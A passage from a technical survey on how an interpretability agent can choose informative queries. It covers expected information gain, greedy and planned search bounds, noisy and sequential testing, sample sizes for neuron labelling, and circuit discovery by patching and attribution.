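The response formula is often easier to use. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, prove that if each hypothesis predicts one definite response, the subtracted term is zero and the EIG equals the entropy of the response. For the wolf sentence, the two responses have probabilities 1/8 and 7/8, so the EIG is 0.54 bits, and the agent doesn't have to compute a posterior. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, show that for equally likely hypotheses and a fixed number of possible responses, the EIG is highest with an even split, where the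 responses divide the hypotheses into groups of equal size.

The subtracted term matters when responses are uncertain. In the MAIA example, a bow tie had a 0.9 probability of raising the neuron's activation if the neuron detects neckties, and 0.1 if it detects expressions or chins. The overall probability of a rise is 0.37, so the response has an entropy of 0.95 bits. But an agent that knew the true hypothesis would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the response, so the EIG is only 0.48 bits. The other formula gives the same result. A rise removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the hypothesis, no rise removes 0.34, and the weighted average is 0.48.

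*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with illustrative numbers, of a query whose response is very unpredictable but reveals almost nothing. In a game of 20 Questions, the player has to identify a person. "Is this person European?" has a response entropy of 0.97 bits, mostly because the player doesn't know who the person is, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a response entropy of 0.89 bits, but the answer would be almost as hard to predict if the player knew the person's name, so the EIG is 0.01 bits.

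Entropy averaged over all possible responses can never rise, but a single response can raise it even when the EIG is positive. In the earlier example, where one of a thousand hypotheses has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 1.5 bits and testing the favourite has an EIG of 0.47 bits. If the favourite fails the test, 999 equally likely hypotheses remain and the entropy rises to almost 10 bits.

Choudhury and colleagues trace the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 in *On a Measure of Information Provided by an Experiment*. Choudhury's and Kobalczyk's teams both cite 1992 work by David MacKay, who brought the idea to machine learning for programs that choose which data to learn from.

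### Scoring 933 psychology experiments

A psychology study shows how far a person's careful choice of experiment can score below the best one available. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) re-examined a classic 1978 experiment that Medin and Schaffer designed to distinguish two theories of how people learn categories. In the exemplar theory, people remember every example they have seen and compare a new object with all of them, while in the prototype theory they compare it with a typical member of each category.

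The objects in the experiment vary in colour, shape, size and number, with two options for each. Participants first learn the categories of nine objects, five in category A and four in category B, and then sort all sixteen. The experimenter decides which objects to teach and how to label them, and 933 designs meet the conditions that Medin and Schaffer set. Ouyang and colleagues wrote both theories as programs that predict how a participant will sort the objects, and computed the EIG of every design for a single participant. The best design had an EIG of 0.08 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The classic design had an EIG of 0.03 nats and ranked near the bottom third.

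Medin and Schaffer looked for an object that the two theories would place in different categories. Their design contains one, but the two theories' predictions for it differ only slightly, and responses to the other objects provide little evidence. The best design has an advantage because responses to all of its objects provide evidence.

Ouyang and colleagues then ran both designs with 60 participants each. On average, one participant's responses yielded 0.15 nats of information in the best design and 0.026 in the classic one, a wider gap than predicted. The total information stopped increasing after about 10 participants in the best design and about 30 in the classic one.

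Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether EIG predicts the actual information gain. Participants saw four coin flips and guessed the next one. One theory was that people assume the coin is fair, and another was that they learn its bias from the flips. After two heads and two tails, both theories give heads a probability of 1/2, so a participant's guess can't distinguish them. After four heads, the probabilities are 1/2 and 5/6, and the EIG from one guess is about 0.09 bits. The researchers added a third theory, that people learn how often the coin switches sides, and compared expected and actual gains for all 16 sequences, using 351 participants. The correlation was at least 0.857 in every comparison of theories.

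These theories gave exact probabilities for every response. An interpretability agent has to estimate these probabilities itself, so its scores will be less reliable.

### How far a greedy agent can fall behind

An agent that always runs the query with the highest EIG is greedy, because it considers only the next step. With reliable yes-or-no responses, this query is always the one that splits the probability most evenly. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved a limit on how much this rule can cost. If the best possible strategy needs Q* queries on average, the greedy agent needs at most

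4 · Q* · ln(1/p_min)

where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For n equally likely hypotheses the factor is 4 ln n, or about 28 for a thousand.

The proof uses the fact that if Q* queries are enough on average, at least one available query must remove at least roughly 1/Q* of the probability. The greedy agent's query removes at least as much. About Q* such queries shrink the remaining probability by a constant factor, and this can happen only a logarithmic number of times before one hypothesis is left. However, Q* is an average, so the greedy agent may be left with hypotheses that even the best strategy needs many queries to identify. Dasgupta treats the case where one hypothesis has more than half of the remaining probability separately. In that case, the greedy agent identifies or rules out that hypothesis in roughly as many queries as the best strategy would take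 to identify it.

Dasgupta measures progress by the probability that a query removes rather than in bits, because the proof needs a measure on which no query becomes more valuable as the list shrinks. EIG lacks this property. The wolf sentence's EIG rises from 0.54 bits at the start to 1 bit once only D (any pet) and E (any animal) remain, while the average share of the original probability that it removes falls from 7/32 to 1/8.

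The factor of 28 is an upper bound, and later work lowered it for the simplest case, in which the hypotheses are equally likely and the responses are yes or no. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists the known guarantees, including a 2012 result by Adler and Heeringa for this case. Their factor is about ln n, the same as for the even split in the worst case. When the probabilities are unequal, no fast method can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP.

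*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) derives guarantees of this kind from a general principle of diminishing returns. A measure of progress is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a query never increases as the agent makes more observations. The probability removed from false hypotheses has this property, so greedy selection removes, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best strategy would remove with the same number of queries.

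Their guarantee for agents that continue until they find the answer has a more troubled history:

- Golovin and Krause originally claimed a single logarithmic factor. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and the corrected paper has the factor (ln(1/p_min) + 1)². For a thousand equally likely hypotheses, this raises the limit from about 8 to about 63.
- Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, recovered a single logarithm, but one of their bounds also grows with the number of available queries.
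- Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed that dependence, with a constant of 4 in front of the logarithm.
- Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, disproved the corrected theorem in the form that allows queries to have different costs. In their example with four tests, the theorem implies that greedy selection is optimal, but it costs 1.15 times as much as the best plan. A computer search found a case with a ratio of 1.3.

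None of this affects Dasgupta's bound, which has its own proof and assumes equal costs.

The guarantees also don't carry over automatically to queries with many possible responses. None of the greedy rules in Zhuo and Nagarajan's list scores queries by entropy, and with more than two responses, the query with the highest EIG may not be the one that removes the most probability on average. Suppose one query divides eight equally likely hypotheses into groups of four and four, and another divides them into groups of six, one and one. The uneven query has the higher EIG, at 1.06 bits against 1, but it eliminates only 3.25 hypotheses on average, while the even query eliminates four.

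### A case where planning ahead wins

Suppose a feature fires on the word "apple". The agent assigns a 70% probability to the hypothesis that it fires on no other word. Otherwise, it fires on exactly one more word, either a fruit or a device: pear or laptop (8% each), plum or phone (4% each), fig or tablet (2% each), lime or screen (1% each). The dataset contains six useful texts, none of which mentions apples. For each text it queries, the agent learns only whether the feature fires somewhere in it.

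| Words in the text | Probability that the feature fires | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| pear, plum, fig, lime | 15% | 0.61 |
| laptop, phone, tablet, screen | 15% | 0.61 |
| pear, laptop | 16% | 0.63 |
| plum, phone | 8% | 0.40 |
| fig, tablet | 4% | 0.24 |
| lime, screen | 2% | 0.14 |

The greedy agent starts with the text about a pear and a laptop. If the feature doesn't fire, plum and phone together now have a probability of 8 in 84, while the three remaining fruits have 7 in 84, so the agent chooses another mixed pair. The same thing happens twice more. If the feature fires only on "apple", the agent needs four queries to establish this.

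An agent that plans ahead tests all the fruits and then all the devices, so it finishes in two queries in that case. It needs 2.35 queries on average over all nine hypotheses, while the greedy agent needs 3.62. Each query the greedy agent chooses is slightly better than the alternatives at that moment, but its choices leave a mixture of fruits and devices that takes several more queries to rule out.

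The gap between the greedy agent and the best strategy can grow without limit. Dasgupta proved that for every n there is a list of 2n + 1 hypotheses on which the best strategy needs fewer than three queries on average and the greedy agent needs at least n/2, which is 50 for a list of 201 hypotheses. Such lists need extremely unequal probabilities, some as low as 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. When all hypotheses are equally likely, greedy selection can still be worse than the best strategy, but by a factor that grows more slowly than log n.

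For a short list of hypotheses, the agent can compute the best plan exactly. Dutta and colleagues do this for equally likely hypotheses by working backwards from small sets. A set with one hypothesis costs nothing. For a larger set C, each query divides C into smaller sets C_y, one for each response, and the lowest possible average cost is

V(C) = min over queries of ( 1 + Σ (|C_y| / |C|) · V(C_y) )

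They used this method for tables of up to 300 items with eight attributes. It becomes impractical for longer tables because the number of sets that can remain grows too fast.

Other rules avoid some of the damage with much less computation. Zhuo and Nagarajan choose the query that eliminates the most hypotheses on average, counting each hypothesis once, however improbable. In the apple example, the text with four fruits eliminates 4.15 hypotheses on average, and the text with a pear and a laptop eliminates 2.8. Their rule therefore tests all the fruits, then all the devices, and matches the planned strategy's average of 2.35 queries. It is guaranteed to come within a factor of 8(1 + ln n) of the optimal strategy for any probabilities, query costs and number of responses.

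*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives a method that chooses queries in groups. The method looks for a group that takes little effort to run and splits the list of hypotheses into small pieces. It runs queries from the group until the list is small enough, then repeats. A single strategy is guaranteed to be within a factor of 3.65 log₂ n of the optimum in the worst case and 7.3 log₂ n on average. These factors are large, about 36 and 73 for a thousand hypotheses, so the method is attractive for having both guarantees and a simple proof.

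### When the list or the prior is wrong

EIG measures only how well a query is expected to distinguish between the hypotheses on the agent's list. If the cat feature responds to contentment, which isn't on the list, the agent ends up giving "cats in any wording" a probability of 1. Every further query then has an EIG of zero, including "The cat hissed at the vet", which would expose the mistake.

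The agent can reserve some probability for an unlisted explanation. If it reserves 10% and assumes that the feature would then fire on any given sentence with probability 1/2, the hissing cat has an EIG of 0.19 bits. Every other sentence for which the cat hypothesis makes a definite prediction has the same EIG. The score therefore gives the agent a reason to keep checking, but it doesn't show which check is most likely to find the error.

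Ouyang and colleagues suggest another adjustment for when the true theory may be missing. The experimenter weights all possible responses equally instead of by how often the theories predict each will occur. In the cat example, this raises the wolf sentence's score from 0.54 to 1.6 bits and leaves the kitten sentence's score at 1 bit. The adjusted score therefore favours queries for which one response would be very surprising.

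A wrong prior can also make the agent choose poor queries. With four hypotheses at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, testing them one by one beats an even split only if those probabilities are right. If the real frequencies are in the reverse order, the agent needs 2.63 queries on average instead of 1.75. A prior of zero is worse, because no response can raise it under Bayes' rule.

Golovin and Krause describe robustness to wrong priors as an open problem. Their worst-case guarantee is strongest when the prior is as even as possible, which is a reason to use equal probabilities when the agent knows little. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to put far too much probability on a few hypotheses, so their system gives equal weight to all hypotheses that fit the evidence, as does that of Kobalczyk and colleagues.

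### Useless distinctions and missing candidates

EIG counts every distinction between hypotheses as equally useful. Suppose a researcher wants to know only whether the cat feature responds to a kind of animal, which is true under C, D and E. "The kitten purred in the garden" has the highest possible EIG, 1 bit. But H (any past-tense sentence) also predicts a yes, so the researcher's best guess after this query is wrong with probability 1/8. "Kittens purr in the garden" has a slightly lower EIG, 0.95 bits, but settles the question.

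Dutta and colleagues give a rule that takes the purpose into account. The agent compares the expected loss from acting on its present beliefs with the expected loss from acting after the query. The query is worth running if the reduction in expected loss outweighs the resources the query uses. In the kitten example, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, the present-tense sentence lowers the expected loss by 3/8 and the past-tense one by 2/8. The rule reduces to EIG if the final task is to report probabilities for all the hypotheses and the loss is logarithmic.

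They also tested a weighted version of EIG per token with an agent that wrote product descriptions. Each simulated user had a hidden preference for tone, length and format, but the automatic checker ignored tone. The agent could ask about each preference before writing, and the weighting gave questions about tone a quarter of the weight of questions about format. With the best settings, 37.5% of its descriptions passed, compared with 4% when it asked nothing, and it used about twice as many tokens.

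Finally, the agent can't score every possible sentence, so in practice a language model proposes a few candidates and the agent chooses among them. If the list contains only the wolf and bed sentences, the agent will choose the wolf sentence at 0.54 bits, although the kitten sentence would have yielded 1 bit. Golovin and Krause show that if each chosen query removes at least half as much probability as the best possible query would, their worst-case limit on the number of queries doubles.

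In the apple example, suppose the agent writes a new text that mentions all four fruits and all four devices. This text has an EIG of 0.88 bits, higher than any of the original six. In 70% of cases the feature doesn't fire on it, and the search ends after one query. Adding this text lowers the greedy agent's average from 3.62 queries to 1.8, which is fewer than the planned strategy needs with the original texts.

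## Noisy responses and repeat measurements

A neural network returns the same activations every time it is given the same text and the same intervention, as Asiaee points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). An agent still has to allow for noise, because a hypothesis covers many texts and a component seldom responds to them all in the same way. The number of extra queries needed can be small or enormous, depending mostly on how far apart the hypotheses' predictions are.

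### Where the noise comes from

An agent needs a cutoff to turn an activation into a yes or a no. In simulations for *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) counted a neuron as firing when its activation was among the top 5%. When an activation is close to the cutoff, a trivial change to the input can turn a yes into a no.

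A feature's response depends on wording even when the meaning stays the same. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 excerpts that activate a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Even an agent with a perfect explanation would therefore see an average of 6% to 15% of the texts that should activate a feature fail to do so.

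Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts. Bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain the failures. Human raters judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The averages probably overstate how reliably features fire, since Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often stopped firing on shortened excerpts.

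The results of interventions are also noisy. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied methods that score every connection in a model over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. A fresh sample of 1,000 prompts from the same source gives a partly different circuit, and new sentence templates can change the circuit far more. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no connections. Using more prompts reduces the variation between samples but doesn't resolve the difference between templates, because an average over both groups describes neither circuit.

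Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that researchers seldom report how uncertain such results are.

Steering adds real randomness if the model samples its next token, because the same query then produces different text each time. The description may also be only roughly true, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M.

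### When 10% of responses are flipped

Suppose that each response to a yes-or-no query has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the true hypothesis predicts. The agent's first query is "The kitten purred in the garden", which splits the eight hypotheses about the cat feature evenly, and the feature fires. Without noise, four hypotheses would remain. Instead, those four now have a probability of 0.225 each and the other four have 0.025 each, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2.47 and the query yields 0.53 bits instead of 1.

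The earlier three-query strategy now finds the right answer only 73% of the time (0.9³), and the agent can't tell from the responses when it is wrong. The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and take a majority vote. The same sentence would return the same activation, so each repeat has to be a new sentence for which every hypothesis makes the same prediction as it did for the original, such as "The kitten chased a leaf across the lawn". With five responses per query, the majority is wrong when at least three are flipped, which happens 0.9% of the time.

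The agent can use fewer readings by stopping as soon as one answer leads by two. If it takes readings in pairs, both readings in a pair are correct with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01. Otherwise they cancel out and the agent takes another pair. The error rate is therefore 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, and the agent needs an average of 2/0.82, or about 2.4, readings.

| Rule | Average readings | Error |
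|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 1 | 10% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 0.9% |
| Stop at a lead of two | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| Majority of nine | 9 | 0.09% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 3.7 | 0.14% |

A fixed vote takes the same number of readings for easy and confusing cases. An agent that stops once one answer leads by two needs only two readings in 82% of cases, because the first two agree.

For the cat feature, repeating the query for each of the three splits until one answer leads by two takes 7.3 queries on average and gives the right answer 96% of the time. No strategy with that accuracy can average fewer than about five queries, because it must remove about 2.7 bits of uncertainty at no more than 0.53 bits per query. Ten percent noise roughly doubles the number of queries this search needs. An agent with a fixed number of queries must also divide them between repeats and new queries, and language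 models sometimes repeat queries needlessly.

All of these numbers are valid only if the flips are independent, which paraphrasing can't guarantee. Tian and colleagues describe features for a broad topic, such as mathematics, that don't fire when a narrower feature, such as one for algebra, fires instead. If all five of the agent's sentences are about algebra, all five give the same wrong result. If the chance of such a shared failure is 2%, no number of paraphrases brings the error below 2%. Repeats should therefore differ as much as possible in every property that doesn't affect the hypotheses' predictions.

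### A general rule for the number of readings

The rule about leads is a special case of a test that works for any two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and any kind of response. Bayes' rule becomes a sum when written with the logarithm of the odds:

ln [p(h₁|data) / p(h₂|data)] = ln [p(h₁) / p(h₂)] + Σ ln [p(y|h₁) / p(y|h₂)]

When 10% of responses are flipped, a response that fits h₁ multiplies the odds of h₁ over h₂ by 9, which adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to the log odds, and a response that fits h₂ subtracts 2.2. The odds therefore depend only on how many more responses fit one hypothesis than the other, and a lead of two gives odds of 81 to 1.

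If h₁ is true, the average amount that one response adds is

D(h₁‖h₂) = Σ p(y|h₁) · ln [p(y|h₁) / p(y|h₂)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the responses that the two hypotheses predict. Here it is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. An agent that starts from even odds and accepts an error probability of α has to accumulate ln((1 − α)/α), which is nearly ln(1/α) when α is small. Dividing the total by the average step gives the number of readings:

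T ≈ ln(1/α) / D(h₁‖h₂)

For an error of 1%, this estimate gives 4.6/1.76 = 2.6 readings. The exact count is 3.7, because a lead of two leaves the error just above 1% and the agent must reach a lead of three, which is more accurate than necessary. The number of readings grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, so about 1.3 more readings divide the error by nine.

The divergence is zero when both hypotheses predict the same responses, so more readings can't tell them apart. It is infinite when h₁ allows a response that h₂ rules out, since seeing that response once would prove h₂ false. A yes-or-no query can't have an EIG above 1 bit, but its divergence can be higher, and the 1.76 above equals 2.5 bits. EIG also shrinks as the agent becomes sure, while the divergence, which measures how fast the odds grow, stays the same.

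The divergence from h₁ to h₂ can differ from the divergence from h₂ to h₁. Suppose a kind of text activates a feature half of the time under h₁ and once in a thousand times under h₂. If h₁ is true, the agent needs only one activation to reach 99% confidence, which takes about two texts on average. If h₂ is true, the agent will probably see no activations, and it needs seven texts without one to reach the same confidence. Showing that a feature does not respond to something therefore tends to take more queries than showing that it does.

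*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to Abraham Wald, who published it in 1945 for a single source of evidence. In 1959 Herman Chernoff extended it to cases where the experimenter also chooses among several experiments. The paper applies it to a program that consults several language models to choose between two answers to a question, but the mathematics also fits an agent choosing among kinds of query.

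They prove that when the permitted error is very small, two kinds of query are nearly always enough. One provides evidence fastest if h₁ is true and the other if h₂ is true, and the agent uses the one that suits the hypothesis better supported so far. Using only one kind can take arbitrarily more queries. They also show that when each response carries little evidence, the best plan with fixed numbers of readings needs four times as many readings as one that can stop early.

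### Hypotheses that barely differ

Noisy responses require many more readings when the hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. If a kind of text activates a feature 55% of the time under one hypothesis and 45% under the other, the divergence is 0.02, and 99% confidence takes about 230 readings instead of three or four. For probabilities of 1/2 + γ and 1/2 − γ, the divergence is about 8γ², so halving the difference quadruples the number of readings.

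The same square appears in a lower bound from *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008). Their learner doesn't assume that any hypothesis is exactly right. The best one on the list is wrong on a share η of inputs, and the learner wants one that is wrong on at most η + ε. In the worst case, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to

d · η² / ε²

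where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the hypotheses between them predict every possible combination of yes and no. The eight cat hypotheses have a VC dimension of 3, since three sentences can produce all eight combinations and four sentences would need 16 hypotheses.

The proof uses a hard case in which one very common input always returns a yes. On each of d − 1 rarer inputs, the probability of a yes is slightly above or below 1/2, and the learner must work out which for most of these inputs. For a neural network, each rare input would stand for a kind of text on which the component fires about half the time. Finding the direction of each small bias, of size γ, takes a number of readings proportional to 1/γ², where γ is roughly ε/η.

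Suppose the best available description is wrong on 10% of texts and the agent wants one that is wrong on at most 11%. The factor η²/ε² is then 100. For a learner that takes random inputs, the corresponding factor is η/ε², or 1,000, because it keeps drawing the common input after it can learn nothing more from it. These factors describe how the number of queries grows and aren't themselves query counts. The constant in front is at most 1/125 in the proof, and the bound applies only when ε is no more than half of η. An agent that tolerates a larger excess error may still get the large reduction in queries that binary search provides.

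Hanneke (2025) showed in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that choosing queries always helps under this kind of noise, which had been an open question for many years. The paper gives an algorithm whose query count has the smallest possible leading term for every class of hypotheses. That term is always smaller than the one for learning from random inputs, by a factor proportional to η. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that, for a fixed confidence level, makes at most about log |H| times as many queries as the best algorithm for the particular problem.

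### Scoring a thousand concepts on random inputs

Many labelling methods run the network on a large set of random inputs rather than choosing queries. They score each concept on a list by how well it matches the neuron's activations and report the highest-scoring one. Yan and colleagues work out how many inputs are needed to trust such a score.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron fires if and only if the concept is present. Hoeffding's inequality states that with n random inputs, the observed share differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To get within 0.05 at 95% confidence, one concept needs 738 inputs. With 1,000 concepts, any of the scores could go wrong, so Yan and colleagues use a union bound, which allots each concept a thousandth of the permitted 5%:

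n ≥ ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,120

Scoring a thousand concepts takes less than three times as many inputs as scoring one, because each input helps to score all of them. The reported concept's true score is guaranteed only to be within 0.1 of the best on the list, because the reported concept may have been overrated by 0.05 and the best one underrated by 0.05.

Ten noise-free yes-or-no queries can separate a thousand hypotheses, and noise accounts for little of the gap between ten queries and 2,120 inputs. With 10% of responses flipped, getting ten bits would still take only about 19 evenly splitting queries. The main difference is that the ten queries identify a concept without measuring how well it fits. They also assume that exactly one hypothesis is right and that the agent can find queries that split the list. The 2,120 inputs measure how well each of the thousand concepts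 fits, averaged over all inputs, and these measurements remain valid if no concept on the list fits well.

Accuracy is also a poor score for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fires on 5% of inputs, a concept that is never present has an accuracy of 95%, so a margin of 0.05 is too wide to distinguish it from a perfect concept.

Other scores avoid this but need more data. Precision, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, uses only the inputs on which the neuron fires. If it fires on 5% of inputs, collecting 2,120 of those takes about 42,000 random inputs. Recall, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron, uses only inputs that contain the concept. If the concept appears once in a thousand inputs, collecting 2,120 of those takes about 2 million random inputs. In simulations with a concept that rare, Yan and colleagues found that recall estimates converged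 much more slowly than precision estimates.

An agent that writes its own texts can avoid most of this sampling. To measure recall for a single concept within 0.05, it needs 738 texts that contain the concept, and it would have to sample about 738,000 texts at random to find that many. Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity the same way. Results obtained this way describe the texts that the writer tends to produce, which may differ from those in ordinary use.

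Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on which inputs are used. They resample the dataset 100 times with replacement, label the neuron each time, and collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. This takes no new readings. For ResNet-50, the most frequent label came up in 67% of runs on average with CLIP-Dissect and 79% with NetDissect, which compares activations with regions that people have marked in images. For another vision network, ConvNeXt-Base, the average with NetDissect was only 28%, so a single run would often have given a different label.

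They give a formula for the probability that the final set contains the right concept, provided that this concept is on the list and beats all others by a margin Δ. With 1,000 concepts, a margin of 0.05 in accuracy and 10,000 inputs, the chance of a wrong label in any one run is below 0.8% under their theory. However, the formula treats the 100 runs as independent, although all of them resample one dataset. If that dataset is misleading, most of the runs will be wrong together. The set is a useful measure of stability, but it may contain the right concept less often than the formula predicts.

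### Checking results as they arrive

Hoeffding's inequality requires the agent to fix the number of inputs in advance, but agents usually check the results as they go and stop once the results are convincing.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one chosen sample size. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of at least one miss to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks, and to certainty with unlimited checks. An agent that stops as soon as the interval excludes some value will tend to stop at those misses. Stopping early is fine if the error rate accounts for every possible stopping point, as the 1.2% error of the lead-of-two rule does.

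Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), makes the same kind of allowance for measurements of interventions. It replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. One way to construct it is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the checks, giving check n a share proportional to 1/n², so that the shares add up to 5% however long the agent continues. This makes the intervals wider, so the agent needs 4,172 samples instead of 738 to get within 0.05.

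A second construction uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value m for the true average. Each new score Y, between 0 and 1, multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the gambler sets λ using earlier scores only. If m is correct, the bets are fair and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every m against which the gambler has reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler quickly reaches 20 units against wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks fast.

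Asiaee tested both constructions on GPT-2 Small with the task about Mary and John. The aim was to certify that a set of attention heads supports the model's answer. Each sample runs the model on an altered prompt with the heads' original activations restored. The score is the fraction of the model's original preference for the right name that this recovers. The table shows how many samples it took to certify that the average recovery was above a threshold.

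| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Above 0.90, Hoeffding | Above 0.90, betting | Above 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting reduced the number of samples by a factor of 18 for the largest set. A narrow margin takes more samples to certify, as the last column shows. The estimate for seven heads is 0.009 above the threshold, and certifying it took more than four times as many samples as certifying the estimate for 13 heads, where the margin is 0.022. As in any patching experiment, each sample can take three runs of the model.

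To test whether the intervals stay valid when checked repeatedly, Asiaee ran 500 trials on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In each trial, the program checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped when the interval first excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of trials, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in all 500.

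CIF also allows an agent to look for failures without distorting the average. The agent draws most interventions from the distribution it originally declared and the rest from where it expects failures, then gives less weight to the kinds of intervention it has oversampled. This didn't reduce the number of samples needed in Asiaee's tests. Showing that a simplified network was poor took a median of 88 samples with plain random sampling and 118 with sampling that followed earlier failures. Certifying a good one took a median of 1,217 with random sampling and 3,800 with the other method. With only five trials of each, the difference between 88 and 118 could be chance.

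A certificate applies only to the declared interventions. One simplified network kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, the simplified network agreed with the original on 99% of tests. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. Both numbers are accurate, and more sampling cannot show which one better describes how faithful the simplification is.

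An agent that selects among many components needs a further correction. If it patches each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and reports the one with the strongest effect, it will tend to pick a head whose measured effect was inflated by chance. The standard remedy again divides the permitted 5% chance of error, here by 144, which raises the fixed-size Hoeffding requirement from 738 samples to 1,732 per head. Unlike a thousand concepts scored on shared inputs, each head needs its own patched runs, so the scan takes about 249,000 runs.

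## Finding the relevant components among many

An agent that explains single components first has to know which ones to study. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and only some of them help it complete the sentence about Mary and John. The agent can look for those heads by patching one at a time, by estimating every head's effect from gradients, or by changing many heads in each query.

### One patch for every component

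Patching k components separately on n inputs takes nk forward passes, one for each component on each input. Two more passes per input provide the original output and the replacement activations, which all k patches share. This comes to 14,600 passes for 144 heads and 100 prompts, which require little compute for a model as small as GPT-2.

The number of passes needed rises steeply as models get larger and components get smaller. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion of these, and each would need its own pass.

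*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) searches the connections between components, or edges. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it cuts the incoming edges one at a time by replacing what the edge carries with the activation from an altered prompt. After each cut, it runs the model and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the full model. If the cut raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays cut for the rest of the search. The remaining edges form the circuit.

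One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Trying every edge takes about 32,000 queries, each on a whole set of prompts. There are about 2⁶⁹⁷ ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000, so the counting bound is only about 700 yes-or-no queries.

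ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can cut the first one it tries without any loss, but then has to keep the other. The result also depends on the replacement activations. On two small transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did poorly with activations from altered inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that ACDC is also slow and misses some heads in circuits that people had mapped by hand.

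Newer models have far more edges. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B and over 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8B. Finding the smallest circuit exactly is computationally intractable, and different circuits can pass the same tests.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let M be the score of interest, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a + δ its activation on the altered one. The gradient ∇M shows how fast M changes with each number in a. If M changed at a constant rate, patching the component would change it by exactly

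Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

The experimenter runs the model forward on both prompts to get the activations, then backward on the original prompt to get the gradients for all components at once. These three passes are enough to estimate the effects of 144 heads or of 2.7 billion neurons. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the same approximation to edges.

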